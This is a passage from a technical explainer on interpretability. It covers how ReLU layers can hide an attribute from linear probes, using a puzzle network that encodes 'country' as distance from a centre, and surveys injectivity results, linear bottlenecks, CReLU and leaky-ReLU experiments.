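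average zᵢ with a country − average zᵢ without = wᵢ·Δ.

A linear predictor can beat the best constant only if the class means differ. So if a probe on the 11 neurons does no better than guessing, each wᵢ·Δ must be zero or very small compared with the spread of the pre-activations.

As a smaller example, suppose that the previous layer has two neurons with activations between 0 and 4, and that mentioning a country raises their average activations by 2 and 1, so Δ = (2, 1). The table shows three neurons that could receive these activations.

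| Incoming weights | Bias | Range of pre-activation | Gap between class averages | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 to 8 | 3 | the gap remains |
| (1, −2) | 8 | 0 to 12 | 0 | there was no gap to lose |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −9 to −1 | −3 | always zero, so the gap is gone |

The puzzle layer needs 11 neurons like the one with weights (1, −2) and 53 like the one with weights (−1, −1). A single neuron like the one with weights (1, 1) would give a linear probe some information about the attribute.

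Negative incoming weights can also keep a neuron below zero, without a large negative bias. The second layer's activations have passed through a ReLU, so none of them is negative. If a neuron's incoming weights are all negative, even a slightly negative bias makes its pre-activation negative for every text. If some of the weights are positive, the bias has to outweigh the largest positive weighted sum that any text produces. Either arrangement would explain the 53 silent neurons, and we can't tell from the signs of their pre-activations alone which one the network uses.

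The 11 active neurons must meet two further conditions. First, their weighted sums must differ between the classes in some way other than the mean, or the later layers could not recover country. In this network they differ in spread, because texts that mention a country lie nearer to a centre than texts that don't. Second, the ReLU must not turn this difference in spread into a difference in means. In the four-point example, it does so for neuron 1 when the bias is 0 instead of 4. The two class means are equal before the ReLU but become 1.5 and 0.5 after it, so a linear probe can partly read c.

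The same problem applies to the puzzle network's active neurons. If their values before the ReLU were often negative, clipping would raise the average activation of the more widely spread class, and the probe could use that difference. Their weights and biases probably keep these values positive for most texts along the directions that matter for country, although clipping in one neuron could also offset clipping in another. The distance rule is about as accurate before the ReLU as after it, which fits the simpler explanation that these neurons clip little.

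These conditions also imply that if someone raised the 53 biases until none of those neurons was ever negative, the ReLU would leave their values unchanged. A linear probe on the activations would then read country with at least about 98% accuracy, without any change to the incoming weights. The network's own answers might get worse, because the fourth layer would receive large numbers from neurons that used to output zero for nearly every text.

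Solvers received the trained network, so they can check the main inference by averaging the second layer's activations over each class, subtracting to get Δ, and multiplying Δ by each of the 64 rows of weights. If the reasoning is right, the product will be close to zero for the 11 active neurons, relative to each neuron's spread, and clearly different from zero for many of the others.

### How the network may have come to be this way

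BlueDot introduces the puzzle by contrasting its network with most others, which it says represent attributes linearly. It doesn't explain how the network was trained, beyond saying that the task was to predict eight attributes from short texts. No post listed on BlueDot's blog from April to November 2026 mentions the puzzle in its title. Solvers have proposed two explanations.

One solver assumes ordinary training and says the encoding arose because the network ran out of free directions. On this view, the network started to use one direction for two attributes, which a later layer reads in different ways. Researchers call it superposition when a layer stores more attributes than it has directions, and the solver presents country as a clear case.

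The layer is probably too large for a lack of space to explain why the linear probe fails on country. Eight independent yes/no attributes have 256 combinations, and eight flat boundaries can divide a seven-dimensional space into at most 255 regions. A layer therefore needs at least eight dimensions to make all eight attributes linearly readable without error. The puzzle layer has 64 neurons. Even if 53 of them had become inactive early in training, for reasons unrelated to country, the remaining 11 would have been enough. This count doesn't allow for the noise in real sentences, which spare dimensions may help with, but the other seven attributes show no sign of crowding, with linear AUCs of 0.995 or higher.

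The prizewinner who found the 53 neurons suspects that BlueDot deliberately trained the network to make country difficult for a linear probe to read at exactly this layer. The cancellation in the 11 active neurons supports this. The layer can accommodate the cancellation easily, because each neuron has to satisfy only one equation, wᵢ·Δ = 0, which leaves nearly all of its weights free to serve the other attributes. But there is no evident reason why training that rewards only correct outputs would satisfy that equation in all 11 neurons. Such training doesn't penalise a linear trace of country in a hidden layer, and a linear trace is useful to later layers.

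The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. A linear probe on the second hidden layer is wrong on about 1% of texts, while the network's own output is wrong on 3.6%. Nonlinear probes on the third layer's activations reach 96% to 97% accuracy, about the same as the output. The third ReLU therefore seems to have removed some information about country as well as making the rest nonlinear, although a stronger nonlinear probe might recover more. It would be strange for a network trained only for accuracy to discard the better copy and rely on a worse one.

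The solvers found more direct evidence by training networks of the same design. Country stayed linearly readable at this layer unless the training discouraged this, even in networks that also encoded it nonlinearly.

The arrangement could still be an accident of ordinary training. The loss depends only on the outputs, so a nonlinear copy of the attribute in the third layer doesn't increase it as long as the fourth layer can read that copy. A neuron that is negative before the ReLU for nearly every text also receives almost no gradient, so further training would do little to reactivate the 53 inactive neurons. Ordinary training could therefore preserve such an arrangement if it ever reached one, but that doesn't readily explain how all 11 active neurons came to cancel the same direction while the other 53 became inactive. A solver who tracked country from layer to layer notes more generally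 that such measurements describe what the trained weights do, not how training produced them.

Deliberate training is the more likely explanation. The puzzle shows that a ReLU network can hide an attribute from a linear probe at one layer and still predict it with 96% accuracy. But if BlueDot trained the network to do this, we can't infer from the puzzle how often it happens in networks not trained to hide anything.

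## What the ReLU left behind in the puzzle network and how the next layer reads it

After the third ReLU, a nonlinear probe can predict country with about 96% accuracy from only seven of the 64 neurons. Three solvers of the BlueDot puzzle described this encoding differently. One said that country depends on the distance from the centre of a plane, another that it depends on the square of a projection, and the third that it is an XOR with food. All three descriptions give nearly the same shape, which is also the shape of neuron 1's activations in the four-point example.

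### Three descriptions of one shape

A prizewinning solver looked for the smallest space that still contains the country attribute by training nonlinear probes that reduce the 64 activations to a few weighted sums and predict country from those sums alone. Two sums gave 97.3% accuracy, about the same as a probe on all 64 activations, and a single sum gave 94.7%. In the plane of the two sums, texts that mention a country form four small groups near the centre, and the other texts lie farther out. The direction from the centre predicts food with 98.3% accuracy and sentiment with 98.0%, but country with only 46.3%.

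Another solver started from the food direction, which is the weight vector of a linear probe for food. A text's projection on this direction is clearly positive if the text mentions food and clearly negative if it doesn't. The projection is also closer to zero if the text mentions a country, so the squared projection predicts country mentions with an AUC of 0.976.

A third solver took the direction that separates country texts from the rest when food is held constant, projected the activations onto it, and flipped the sign depending on whether the text mentions food. This raised the accuracy of a linear probe for country from 43% to 93%. The solver concluded that the layer encodes country as an XOR with food.

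The four-point example shows why all three methods work. We subtract 4 from h₁ to put the centre at zero, and set f to +1 for texts that mention food and −1 for the others. The position s of each text is then as follows.

| Food | Country | Position s | Distance from centre | s² | f·s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
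| no | no | −3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Each of the last three columns separates the country texts with one threshold. Write k = −1 for texts that mention a country and k = +1 for the others. The position is then

s = 2f + f·k.

This sum has a term for food and a term for the product of food and country, but no term for country alone, so a linear probe can't read country from it. Multiplying by f gives f·s = 2 + k, because f² = 1. Since f is also the sign of s, f·s is the distance from the centre. Squaring gives s² = 5 + 4k. The three solvers applied different nonlinear functions to the same position, and each function turned the product into a term in k alone.

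The XOR description is consistent with the earlier finding that no XOR, AND or OR of two other attributes matches the country label for more than 51.2% of texts. That test combined only labels, while the XOR in the encoding combines food with whether a text lies in the upper or lower half of its food group. The upper texts in the table are those at 3 and −1, and for both, exactly one of food and country is true. None of the eight labels records which half a text is in, so the label test could not detect this XOR.

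The formula also predicts that a linear probe trained to detect whether exactly one of food and country is true (their XOR) should score above chance at this layer, because a single threshold classifies three of the four points in the table correctly. A linear probe would then read the XOR more easily than it reads one of the two attributes.

The distance rule was already about as accurate before the third ReLU as after it, so clipping there did not create this encoding. The dartboard pattern must also be visible in some projection of the second layer's activations, because the third layer's pre-activations are a linear function of them. If a ReLU moved the country texts into the middle, it was an earlier one.

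### What a quadratic probe adds

The solver who identified the food direction found it with a quadratic probe, after trying two simpler tests. One assigned each text to the class with the nearer mean and was right for 49.5% of texts. This rule is a linear probe, because the points equally far from two means form a flat boundary. It fails whenever the classes are arranged like a dartboard, in rings around the same centre. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the country texts have no single centre, although the solver took it as evidence of that.

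The other test used the length of the activation vector. It gave an AUC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the ranking reversed, so country texts tend to have shorter vectors. Length is an imperfect measure here because it is measured from the origin. ReLU activations are never negative, so the origin is at a corner of the space rather than in the middle of the texts.

A quadratic probe doesn't need to be told where the centre is. Its score is

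xᵀAx + w·x + b,

where x is the list of activations and A is a symmetric table with a weight for every pair of them. To fit it, a researcher adds all squares and products of the activations as extra inputs to a logistic regression, so the problem remains convex. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular axes along which the products disappear, leaving

λ₁s₁² + λ₂s₂² + … + w·x + b,

where sᵢ is the projection on axis i and λᵢ is its eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue lowers the score in both directions away from the centre. If all eigenvalues have the same sign, the boundary closes into an ellipse or its higher-dimensional equivalent. With mixed signs it opens out like a hyperbola. If one eigenvalue is much larger in size than the rest, the boundary is close to two parallel planes with a slab between them.

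The solver reduced the 64 activations to their first eight principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted a quadratic probe to those. The probe reached an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.86 using two components and 0.99 using about twelve. The probe's eight eigenvalues were −8.47, −2.58, −0.93, −0.83, −0.52, −0.46, −0.07 and 0.70. The axis with eigenvalue −8.47 predicted country with an AUC of 0.944 on its own, and its cosine similarity with the food direction was 0.87. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 in absolute value, so the match is not due to chance, although the two directions are still 29 degrees apart.

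The second eigenvalue helps reconcile the slab with the dartboard. If only the two largest eigenvalues mattered, the boundary would be an ellipse about 1.8 times as long along the second axis as along the first (the square root of 8.47/2.58). The solver who found the plane also reported an elliptical boundary, using a different method. A long ellipse looks like a slab when only its short axis is measured, which is why a single axis does so well but doesn't fully describe the boundary.

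The sizes of eigenvalues can mislead because they change when one activation is rescaled. An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves only the number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. An axis can also have a large eigenvalue but contribute almost nothing to the score if the texts barely vary along it. Testing the main axis by itself, as the solver did, guards against this.

A quadratic probe is a principled choice to try before other nonlinear ones, because the family of quadratic probes stays the same when a layer is re-expressed in different coordinates by an invertible linear map and a shift. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, among probe families formed by weighted sums of finitely many fixed functions, the only non-trivial ones with this property are the polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and quadratic probes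 are next at degree 2. Lee and Kondor also hid two yes/no attributes in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could tell if the two were equal, which is XOR with the answers reversed. Linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and quadratic probes 100%.

The drawback of a full quadratic probe is its number of parameters, which is 2,145 on 64 activations, compared with 65 for a linear probe. When Lee and Kondor used probes to detect subject-verb agreement in small language models, the gap between training and test scores was 5 to 11 times larger for full quadratic probes than for a restricted version. The restricted version replaces the table A with a single product of two weighted sums. The squared food projection is the special case in which those two sums are the same. The puzzle solver kept the number of parameters down to 45 by fitting only eight principal components.

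### Evidence that the network uses the distance

Probes show that country can be computed from the plane, but the network might not use the plane. To test this, the solver who found the plane split each text's 64 activations into a position in the plane and a remainder in the other 62 dimensions, changed only the position, and ran the last two layers on the result.

When the solver placed texts at many positions across the plane, the network predicted a country inside an ellipse around the centre and no country outside it. Moving texts without a country straight towards the centre flipped the network's answer for 82.1% of them, and moving texts with a country outward flipped it for 99.2%. Each of the other seven answers changed for about 1% of texts. The inward rate may be lower because an inward move can stop short of the ellipse in its narrow direction, while a long enough outward move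 leaves the ellipse in any direction.

Next, without using a probe or labels, the solver computed the gradient of the country output with respect to the 64 activations for each text. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would affect the output most. Two dimensions accounted for 97.3% of the variation in these gradients, so the country output is sensitive to almost only two dimensions of the activations, as the dartboard suggests.

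The plane of the gradients and the plane of the best probe are similar but not identical, with an overlap of 0.757 on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Less accurate probes scored around 0.33, so a probe can find the right structure in a plane tilted away from that of the gradients. Some of the mismatch may come from the outgoing weights of the 53 silent neurons. These weights affect the gradient but, as in the four-point example, hardly affect the answers, so training only weakly constrained their values.

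The solver also replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy for country fell to 50.1%, while the other attributes lost at most about two percentage points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane. That is probably right, but the average position in a dartboard is close to the centre, where the network answers "yes". If the edit made the network answer "yes" for every text, accuracy would be about 50% even if a weak copy of country elsewhere still shifted the output slightly. The AUC of the edited network's output would reveal such a copy, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

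The solver who described the XOR used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method for finding the part of a layer that controls an attribute. DAS multiplies the activations by a trained invertible matrix, replaces some of the resulting coordinates with those from another input, and converts the result back into activations. Training adjusts the matrix so that the network gives the answer expected if only the chosen attribute had changed. The solver reported that replacing a single coordinate was enough to flip the country output, which fits the finding that most of the information lies along one axis.

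### How the next layer turns distance into a linear signal

The fourth layer makes country linearly readable again. According to the solver who traced this step, the 16 units most important for country all work in roughly the same way. If p is a text's position in the plane, measured from the centre, each unit computes

uᵢ = ReLU(nᵢ·p − tᵢ).

The incoming weights determine nᵢ, the direction the unit faces. The bias largely determines tᵢ, which sets how far the unit's line is from the centre. The unit outputs zero on one side of that line, and its activation grows with distance from the line on the other. The 16 units face outward in different directions, so a text far from the centre in any direction activates the units that face that way.

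Four units are enough to show why the sum approximates distance. Suppose they face right, left, up and down, and their lines all pass through the centre. At position (p₁, p₂) their activations add up to |p₁| + |p₂|, by the same cancellation that gave an absolute value in the four-point example. At a distance of 1 from the centre, this sum is 1 straight to the right but 1.41 on the diagonal, so the points where it equals a given threshold form a diamond. With 16 evenly spaced units, the sum at a distance of 1 varies by only 2% with direction, from 5.03 to 5.13, and the boundary is a 16-sided polygon that is hard to tell from a circle. The directions in the puzzle network are unevenly spaced, which according to the solver makes the boundary more of an ellipse.

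The biases can also move the lines away from the centre. If all the lines were at a distance of 1.5 from it, a text at a distance of 1 would activate none of the 16 units, and a text at a distance of 3 would activate five or six. The sum would be zero for the first text and clearly positive for the second. This works only if the lines pass among the texts, as with the corner of the V in the four-point example.

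The ReLU clips each of these units for some texts and not others, whereas it clips the 53 silent neurons of the third layer for nearly all texts. The units differ in which texts they respond to, and these differences encode the distance.

### Repeating the diagnosis on another network

A researcher who suspects a hidden attribute in another network can run the same tests in order of increasing effort: a linear probe, a small nonlinear probe, a quadratic probe with its eigenvalues, and then an intervention. Each test can mislead in a different way.

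A linear probe may fail because it missed a nonlinear copy, but a successful probe can mislead too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both kinds of misleading result in image networks trained to count objects. Probes could read the count from the final layer's representations of the objects, but replacing those representations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

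*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar split within a single probe. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, and made two rankings of the features, one by their weight in the probe and one by their effect on the model's output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the first.

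A nonlinear probe has more freedom to compute an attribute that the network never uses. Another entrant in the BlueDot competition demonstrated this with a network of the same design, trained to encode country in three neurons as the distance from the centre of a sphere. At one stage, that distance predicted country with an AUC of 0.9998, but switching the three activations from values typical of "no" to values typical of "yes" raised the pre-activation of the country output by only 0.02. The network was reading country from the other 61 neurons. After further training that rewarded the network for responding to such edits, the same switch raised the pre-activation by 3.1. The AUC was still 0.9997, so it did not indicate whether the network used the encoding.

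A quadratic probe can't detect everything that a small nonlinear network can. Lee and Kondor placed points around a circle with alternating labels, in patterns of increasing complexity. When a pattern needed a polynomial of degree N, probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance. So if a small nonlinear probe succeeds where a quadratic one fails, the attribute may need a higher degree. A quadratic probe's success also doesn't prove that the layer contains a dartboard. The solver who found the plane later trained a network in which three other attributes determine which of eight neurons holds the answer for country, and a quadratic probe still reached about 99% accuracy. The eigenvalues and a plot along the main axes are better evidence of the shape than the probe's accuracy.

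Interventions are the strongest test of use, but they can put a network into states that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for activations that fill a circle. A point that combines one coordinate from each of two activations can be up to 1.41 times the radius from the centre. If distance from the centre encodes an attribute, this can reverse the answer. Suppose the country texts lie within a distance of 1, and two of them are at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Combining the first coordinate of the first text with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), at a distance of 1.27, so the network would answer "no" for a mixture of two "yes" texts.

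An unnatural state can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added ReLU neurons to language models and set their biases so low that they output zero on every test prompt, which left the models' behaviour unchanged. But some edits pushed the added neurons above zero, and those neurons then produced the answer the researcher hoped for. Measuring how far an edited activation lay from its nearest natural neighbours did little to detect these cases, and DAS was especially prone to them. On a task about gendered pronouns, when the added neurons had visibly abnormal effects on later activations, they accounted for most of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes.

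In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of such false successes in at most 0.8% of cases. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% on one task, but only when they barred DAS from using the model's main directions. To detect false successes, they propose limiting every later neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then checking whether the edit's effect remains. This check works less well when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

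The puzzle network is small enough for a solver to run this check on every neuron in its fourth layer. The check would be worth running because an edit in the plane may give some of the 53 silent neurons values they never have on real texts, including negative values, which a ReLU can't output. The gradient test avoids this problem because it uses activations from real texts without editing them, and its agreement with the edits is a good reason to believe both results.

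An intervention is weak evidence about how a network computes if the map that defines it is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, interventions based on such maps succeeded 100% of the time on untrained language models with random weights. This objection applies much less to the edits in the puzzle's plane, because the plane is a linear projection and the ellipse that separates "yes" from "no" came from the network's own output.

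## Narrow layers in which clipping merges inputs for good

In the BlueDot network, the third ReLU removed the linear copy of country but left a nonlinear copy that the fourth layer could use. A ReLU can also erase an attribute completely by giving the same activations to inputs that have it and inputs that don't. This is most likely to happen in narrow layers, which is why MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network that Google researchers designed for phones in 2018, has no activation function in its narrow layers.

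### A spiral passed through random ReLU layers

*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a spiral in the plane. A random matrix maps each point to m weighted sums of its two coordinates, a ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and the inverse of the matrix maps the result back to the plane. With m = 2 or 3, parts of the spiral collapse onto each other. With m = 15 or 30, the ReLU distorts the spiral heavily but its points remain distinct.

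They also calculate how much of the input space collapses on average. Suppose a layer has n inputs, m neurons and no biases, and each neuron's weight vector is as likely as its negative. Each neuron is then active (has a positive pre-activation) at any given input with probability ½. A region of inputs keeps its full dimension only if at least n neurons are active there, so the average share that does so is the probability of getting at least n heads in m coin tosses. For a plane (n = 2), the share that collapses is (1 + m)/2ᵐ.

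| Neurons | Average share of the plane that collapses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 15 | 0.05% |
| 30 | 0.000003% |

In a layer with no more neurons than inputs, a region of input space can keep its full dimension only if the ReLU changes nothing there. Such a layer can therefore be nonlinear only by losing information, while a much wider layer can be highly nonlinear and still keep nearly all of it.

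### Linear bottlenecks in MobileNetV2 and later networks

MobileNetV2 alternates narrow and wide layers. A block might start with 64 numbers per pixel, one for each channel. The first layer expands them to 384 and applies ReLU6, a ReLU that also caps activations at 6. The second filters each channel separately over a 3×3 neighbourhood and applies ReLU6 again. The third computes 128 weighted sums without applying an activation function. Sandler and colleagues call this a linear bottleneck.

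"MobileNetV2: Inverted Residuals and Linear Bottlenecks" reports that performance fell by several percent when an activation function was put back into the narrow layers. The nonlinear version could have matched the linear one, because biases and scaling can always keep the pre-activations in the range where the activation function leaves them unchanged, as the paper notes. Training didn't find that solution. The result is consistent with clipping destroying useful information, but clipping also blocks gradients, and an accuracy figure can't separate the two effects.

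Later designers kept the wide layer in the middle. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) credits MobileNetV2 with popularising this shape and notes that transformer blocks have it too, with a hidden layer four times as wide as the input. Adopting the shape raised the accuracy of that paper's own network from 80.5% to 80.6%, and that of a larger version from 81.9% to 82.6%. *Restructurable Activation Networks* (2022) defines the shape by the nonlinearity acting in the wide layer. *MobileNetV4* (2024) generalises the block further and reaches 87% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs. Designers disagree more about where to put the skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. MobileNetV2 runs them between narrow layers, but *Rethinking Bottleneck Structure for Efficient Mobile Network Design* (2020) reports better results with connections between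 wide ones. All these comparisons concern whole blocks, so the 2018 ablation is still the more direct evidence about clipping in narrow layers.

### How many neurons must be active

A layer is one-to-one, or injective, if different inputs always give different activations. In *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) prove that a ReLU layer without biases is one-to-one exactly when, at every input, the weight vectors of the active neurons span the input space. A neuron counts as active here if its weighted sum is zero or positive. An n-dimensional input space therefore requires at least n active neurons at every input. With fewer, the input can move slightly in some direction without changing any active neuron's weighted sum, while the other neurons still output zero.

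For example, a layer with a two-dimensional input might have three neurons with the weights (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in evenly spaced directions. The pre-activations are 2, −1 and −1 at the input (2, 0), and 2, −0.13 and −1.87 at (2, 1). The ReLU turns both into (2, 0, 0), so an attribute that depends on the second coordinate is lost here. Four neurons with the weights (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) keep the two inputs distinct, giving (2, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1, 0). Inside each quadrant, two of these neurons with perpendicular weights are active.

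A layer needs at least 2n neurons to keep all n-dimensional inputs distinct. At an input x where no pre-activation is zero, each neuron is active at exactly one of x and −x. Each of these two inputs needs at least n active neurons, so the layer needs at least 2n. Puthawala and colleagues also prove that a layer that keeps all inputs distinct with exactly 2n neurons must consist of opposite pairs, in which one neuron's weights are a negative multiple of the other's.

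A layer with random weights needs more neurons, because it has to work even in its worst direction. About half the neurons are active at any one input, so slightly more than 2n are enough for that input. But if the weights are independent and normally distributed, almost any 2n of the neurons have a direction in which nearly all of them are negative. The n active neurons must then come from the remaining m − 2n, about half of which are active in that direction. This requires (m − 2n)/2 ≥ n, or m ≥ 4n.

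Puthawala and colleagues showed that 3.3 neurons per input are too few to make the layer one-to-one and that 10.5 are enough. A later calculation based on geometry predicted a threshold of 8.34. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2023) refuted that prediction by proving that about 7.65 are enough, and they used methods from statistical physics to predict a threshold of 6.698. In *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, Xie (2026) proved that a sharp threshold exists and lies between 4 and 7, with numerical values near 6.698. As the layer grows, the probability that it is one-to-one tends to zero below the threshold and to one above it.

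MobileNetV2's wide layers have six neurons per input dimension, which is just under the threshold, so a large random layer of that shape would almost certainly merge some inputs. The threshold only determines whether any inputs merge, however few. The coin-toss formula estimates how many do, and with 16 input dimensions and 96 neurons it gives a collapsed share of about two in a trillion, so the merging would hardly ever matter.

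Neither result describes trained weights, so Sandler and colleagues counted the positive channels in MobileNetV2. At least a sixth of a wide layer's channels must be positive for its input to be recoverable. Before training, about half were positive, with little variation. After training, the average was much the same, but the share varied much more, and in two layers it no longer stayed above one sixth.

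### How biases and the range of the data change the condition

If inputs can be arbitrarily large or small, biases never help a layer keep inputs distinct, and they can stop it from doing so. Puthawala and colleagues prove that neurons with negative biases don't count towards the condition, since they are all inactive for inputs near zero. Positive biases don't help either, because they become negligible for inputs far from zero.

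Real data has a limited range, and whether a layer merges inputs within that range depends heavily on its biases. *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024) gives methods for estimating how negative each bias can be before a layer merges inputs from a given range. Suppose a layer has one input x, which lies between −3 and 3. A single neuron with weight 1 keeps all inputs distinct only if its bias is at least 3, so that it never clips. Two neurons with weights 1 and −1 can do so with biases of zero. If both biases are −1, every x between −1 and 1 gives (0, 0), which is harmless if the data never falls in that interval.

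A layer can therefore fail the general condition without merging any inputs that occur. The four-point example did this with two inputs and only one active neuron. Later layers of a ReLU network can also keep inputs distinct more easily than the first, because they receive only non-negative inputs.

### Opposite pairs in trained networks

As in the four-point example, a pair of neurons with opposite weights preserves the weighted sum x, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Trained networks sometimes develop such pairs. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016), Shang, Sohn and colleagues matched each filter (a channel's set of weights) in the image network AlexNet with the filter most opposite to it. In the first layer, the matched filters were far more opposed than random ones would be, but the difference shrank in deeper layers.

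A network that has to learn each filter twice wastes parameters. Shang and colleagues therefore computed each filter once and passed on both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), a scheme they call CReLU. The table shows average test errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Activation | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.4 million | 10.20% | 38.52% |
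| ReLU, twice the filters | 5.6 million | 9.87% | 36.73% |
| Absolute value | 1.4 million | 10.26% | 37.24% |
| CReLU | 2.8 million | 9.39% | 33.76% |
| CReLU, half the filters | 0.7 million | 9.44% | 36.20% |

CReLU with half the filters beat an ordinary ReLU network with eight times as many parameters. The absolute value, which keeps the size of z but discards its sign, did less well. On CIFAR-10, the CReLU network had a higher training error than the ReLU baseline (4.23% against 1.09%) but a lower test error, so part of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than from keeping information that the network needed and ReLU lost.

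The gains were smaller in a later comparison. Cai, Huang and Peng (2021), in *Reborn Mechanism*, tested activation functions in three image networks on six datasets. CReLU beat ReLU in 14 of the 18 combinations, but never by more than 0.62 percentage points. On the shallowest network, CReLU did worse than ReLU as often as it did better.

### Why a leaky slope often changes little

The theory is almost trivial for leaky ReLU, because the layer is one-to-one for any positive slope if the weighted sums alone determine the input. Maillard and colleagues remark that the interesting question is then how stable the inverse is, since noise can hide differences that a small slope has shrunk.

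The experiments with small slopes fit this. *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolution Network* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports a CIFAR-10 error of 12.45% with ReLU, 12.66% with a slope of 0.01 and 11.20% with a slope of 0.18. On ImageNet, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that learning the slopes during training cut the error from 33.82% to 32.64%. The learned slope was about 0.6 to 0.7 in the first layer and tended to be smaller in deeper layers. AlexNet's opposite pairs were also concentrated in the first layers, so both results suggest that the sign of a weighted sum matters most near the input.

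Leaky ReLU did not always produce even these modest gains. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, it did better than ReLU in only 5 of the 18 combinations, with differences between −0.52 and +0.41 percentage points. Some of these differences are probably noise, but if ReLU were losing a lot of information the network needed, leaky ReLU should have produced a larger and more consistent gain.

The evidence from language models is also mixed:

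- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) found essentially no cost in replacing GELU with leaky ReLU in a variant of GPT-2.
- *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared ReLU with two one-to-one functions, sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU). On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the ReLU models scored 0.208 to 0.219, while all the others scored at least 0.224. Sigmoid and softplus also differ from ReLU in being smooth and never having a slope of exactly zero, so the gap may not be due to merging.
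- *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied a model with SiLU, which resembles GELU and gives small negative outputs. Reversing the sign of those outputs in a selected 2% of neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.50 to 2,277. The trained model clearly relies on the sign, but a model trained with ReLU from the start might have learned to do without it.
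- *Training nGPT* (2026) used squared ReLU, which clips every negative value, in models of up to 30 billion parameters. An alternative called SwiGLU reduced the loss by about 1% but ran up to 5% slower.

Large models that clip all negative values to zero can evidently perform well. They apply the clipping in wide layers with skip connections around them, so little may depend on any one clipped value.

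### What skip connections preserve

A skip connection gives a block's input a route around the block's activation functions. In ResNets, which apply a ReLU after adding the input to the block's output, it also reduces clipping. Zhang, Yan and colleagues analyse networks with random initial weights and no biases in *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning* (2024). Without the skip connection, the pre-activations at the last ReLU of a block have a mean of zero, so many of them are negative. Adding the input, which is non-negative after the previous ReLU, raises the mean and keeps more neurons active. They found that in networks without skip connections, the output was about as unlike the input as noise after five layers.

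Skip connections make it easy to preserve the input, but they don't guarantee it. A block that computes ReLU(−x) turns the sum into

x + ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x),

which merges all negative inputs even though nothing clips the sum itself.

### One-to-one layers can still hide an attribute

A layer that merges nothing can still defeat a linear probe. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1, and let the attribute be whether their signs differ, which is XOR again. Layers A and B below each have four neurons in two opposite pairs, so both are one-to-one for every possible input:

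- Layer A: ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂), ReLU(−x₂)
- Layer B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

| Input | Signs differ | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | no | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | no | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | yes | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | yes | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 2) |

In layer A, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess. In layer B, the last two activations add up to 2 if the signs differ and to 0 otherwise. The two layers have the same number of neurons and the same biases, and preserve the same information, so they differ only in the directions of their weights.

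It's therefore easy to mistake a hidden attribute for a lost one. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained image networks to reproduce a single image, then classified handwritten digits from each layer's activations with a simple linear classifier. The error rose in the middle layers and fell again in later ones. They describe this as a loss and recovery of information, but warn that a layer can keep information that their classifier misses. The data-processing inequality supports the warning, because later layers in a plain stack can't contain information about the digits that the middle layers had lost.

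Merging inputs need not hurt the task. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes has to give the same answer to many different photographs, so it can discard some of their differences early. BlueDot's third layer has only 11 regularly active neurons, so it passes on at most about 11 dimensions of its input for most texts, yet the network still predicts all eight attributes. Merging does damage only when it combines inputs with different values of an attribute the network needs. A researcher can count active neurons to find where merging is possible, but has to check that inputs with different values of an attribute share the same activations before concluding that the attribute is lost.

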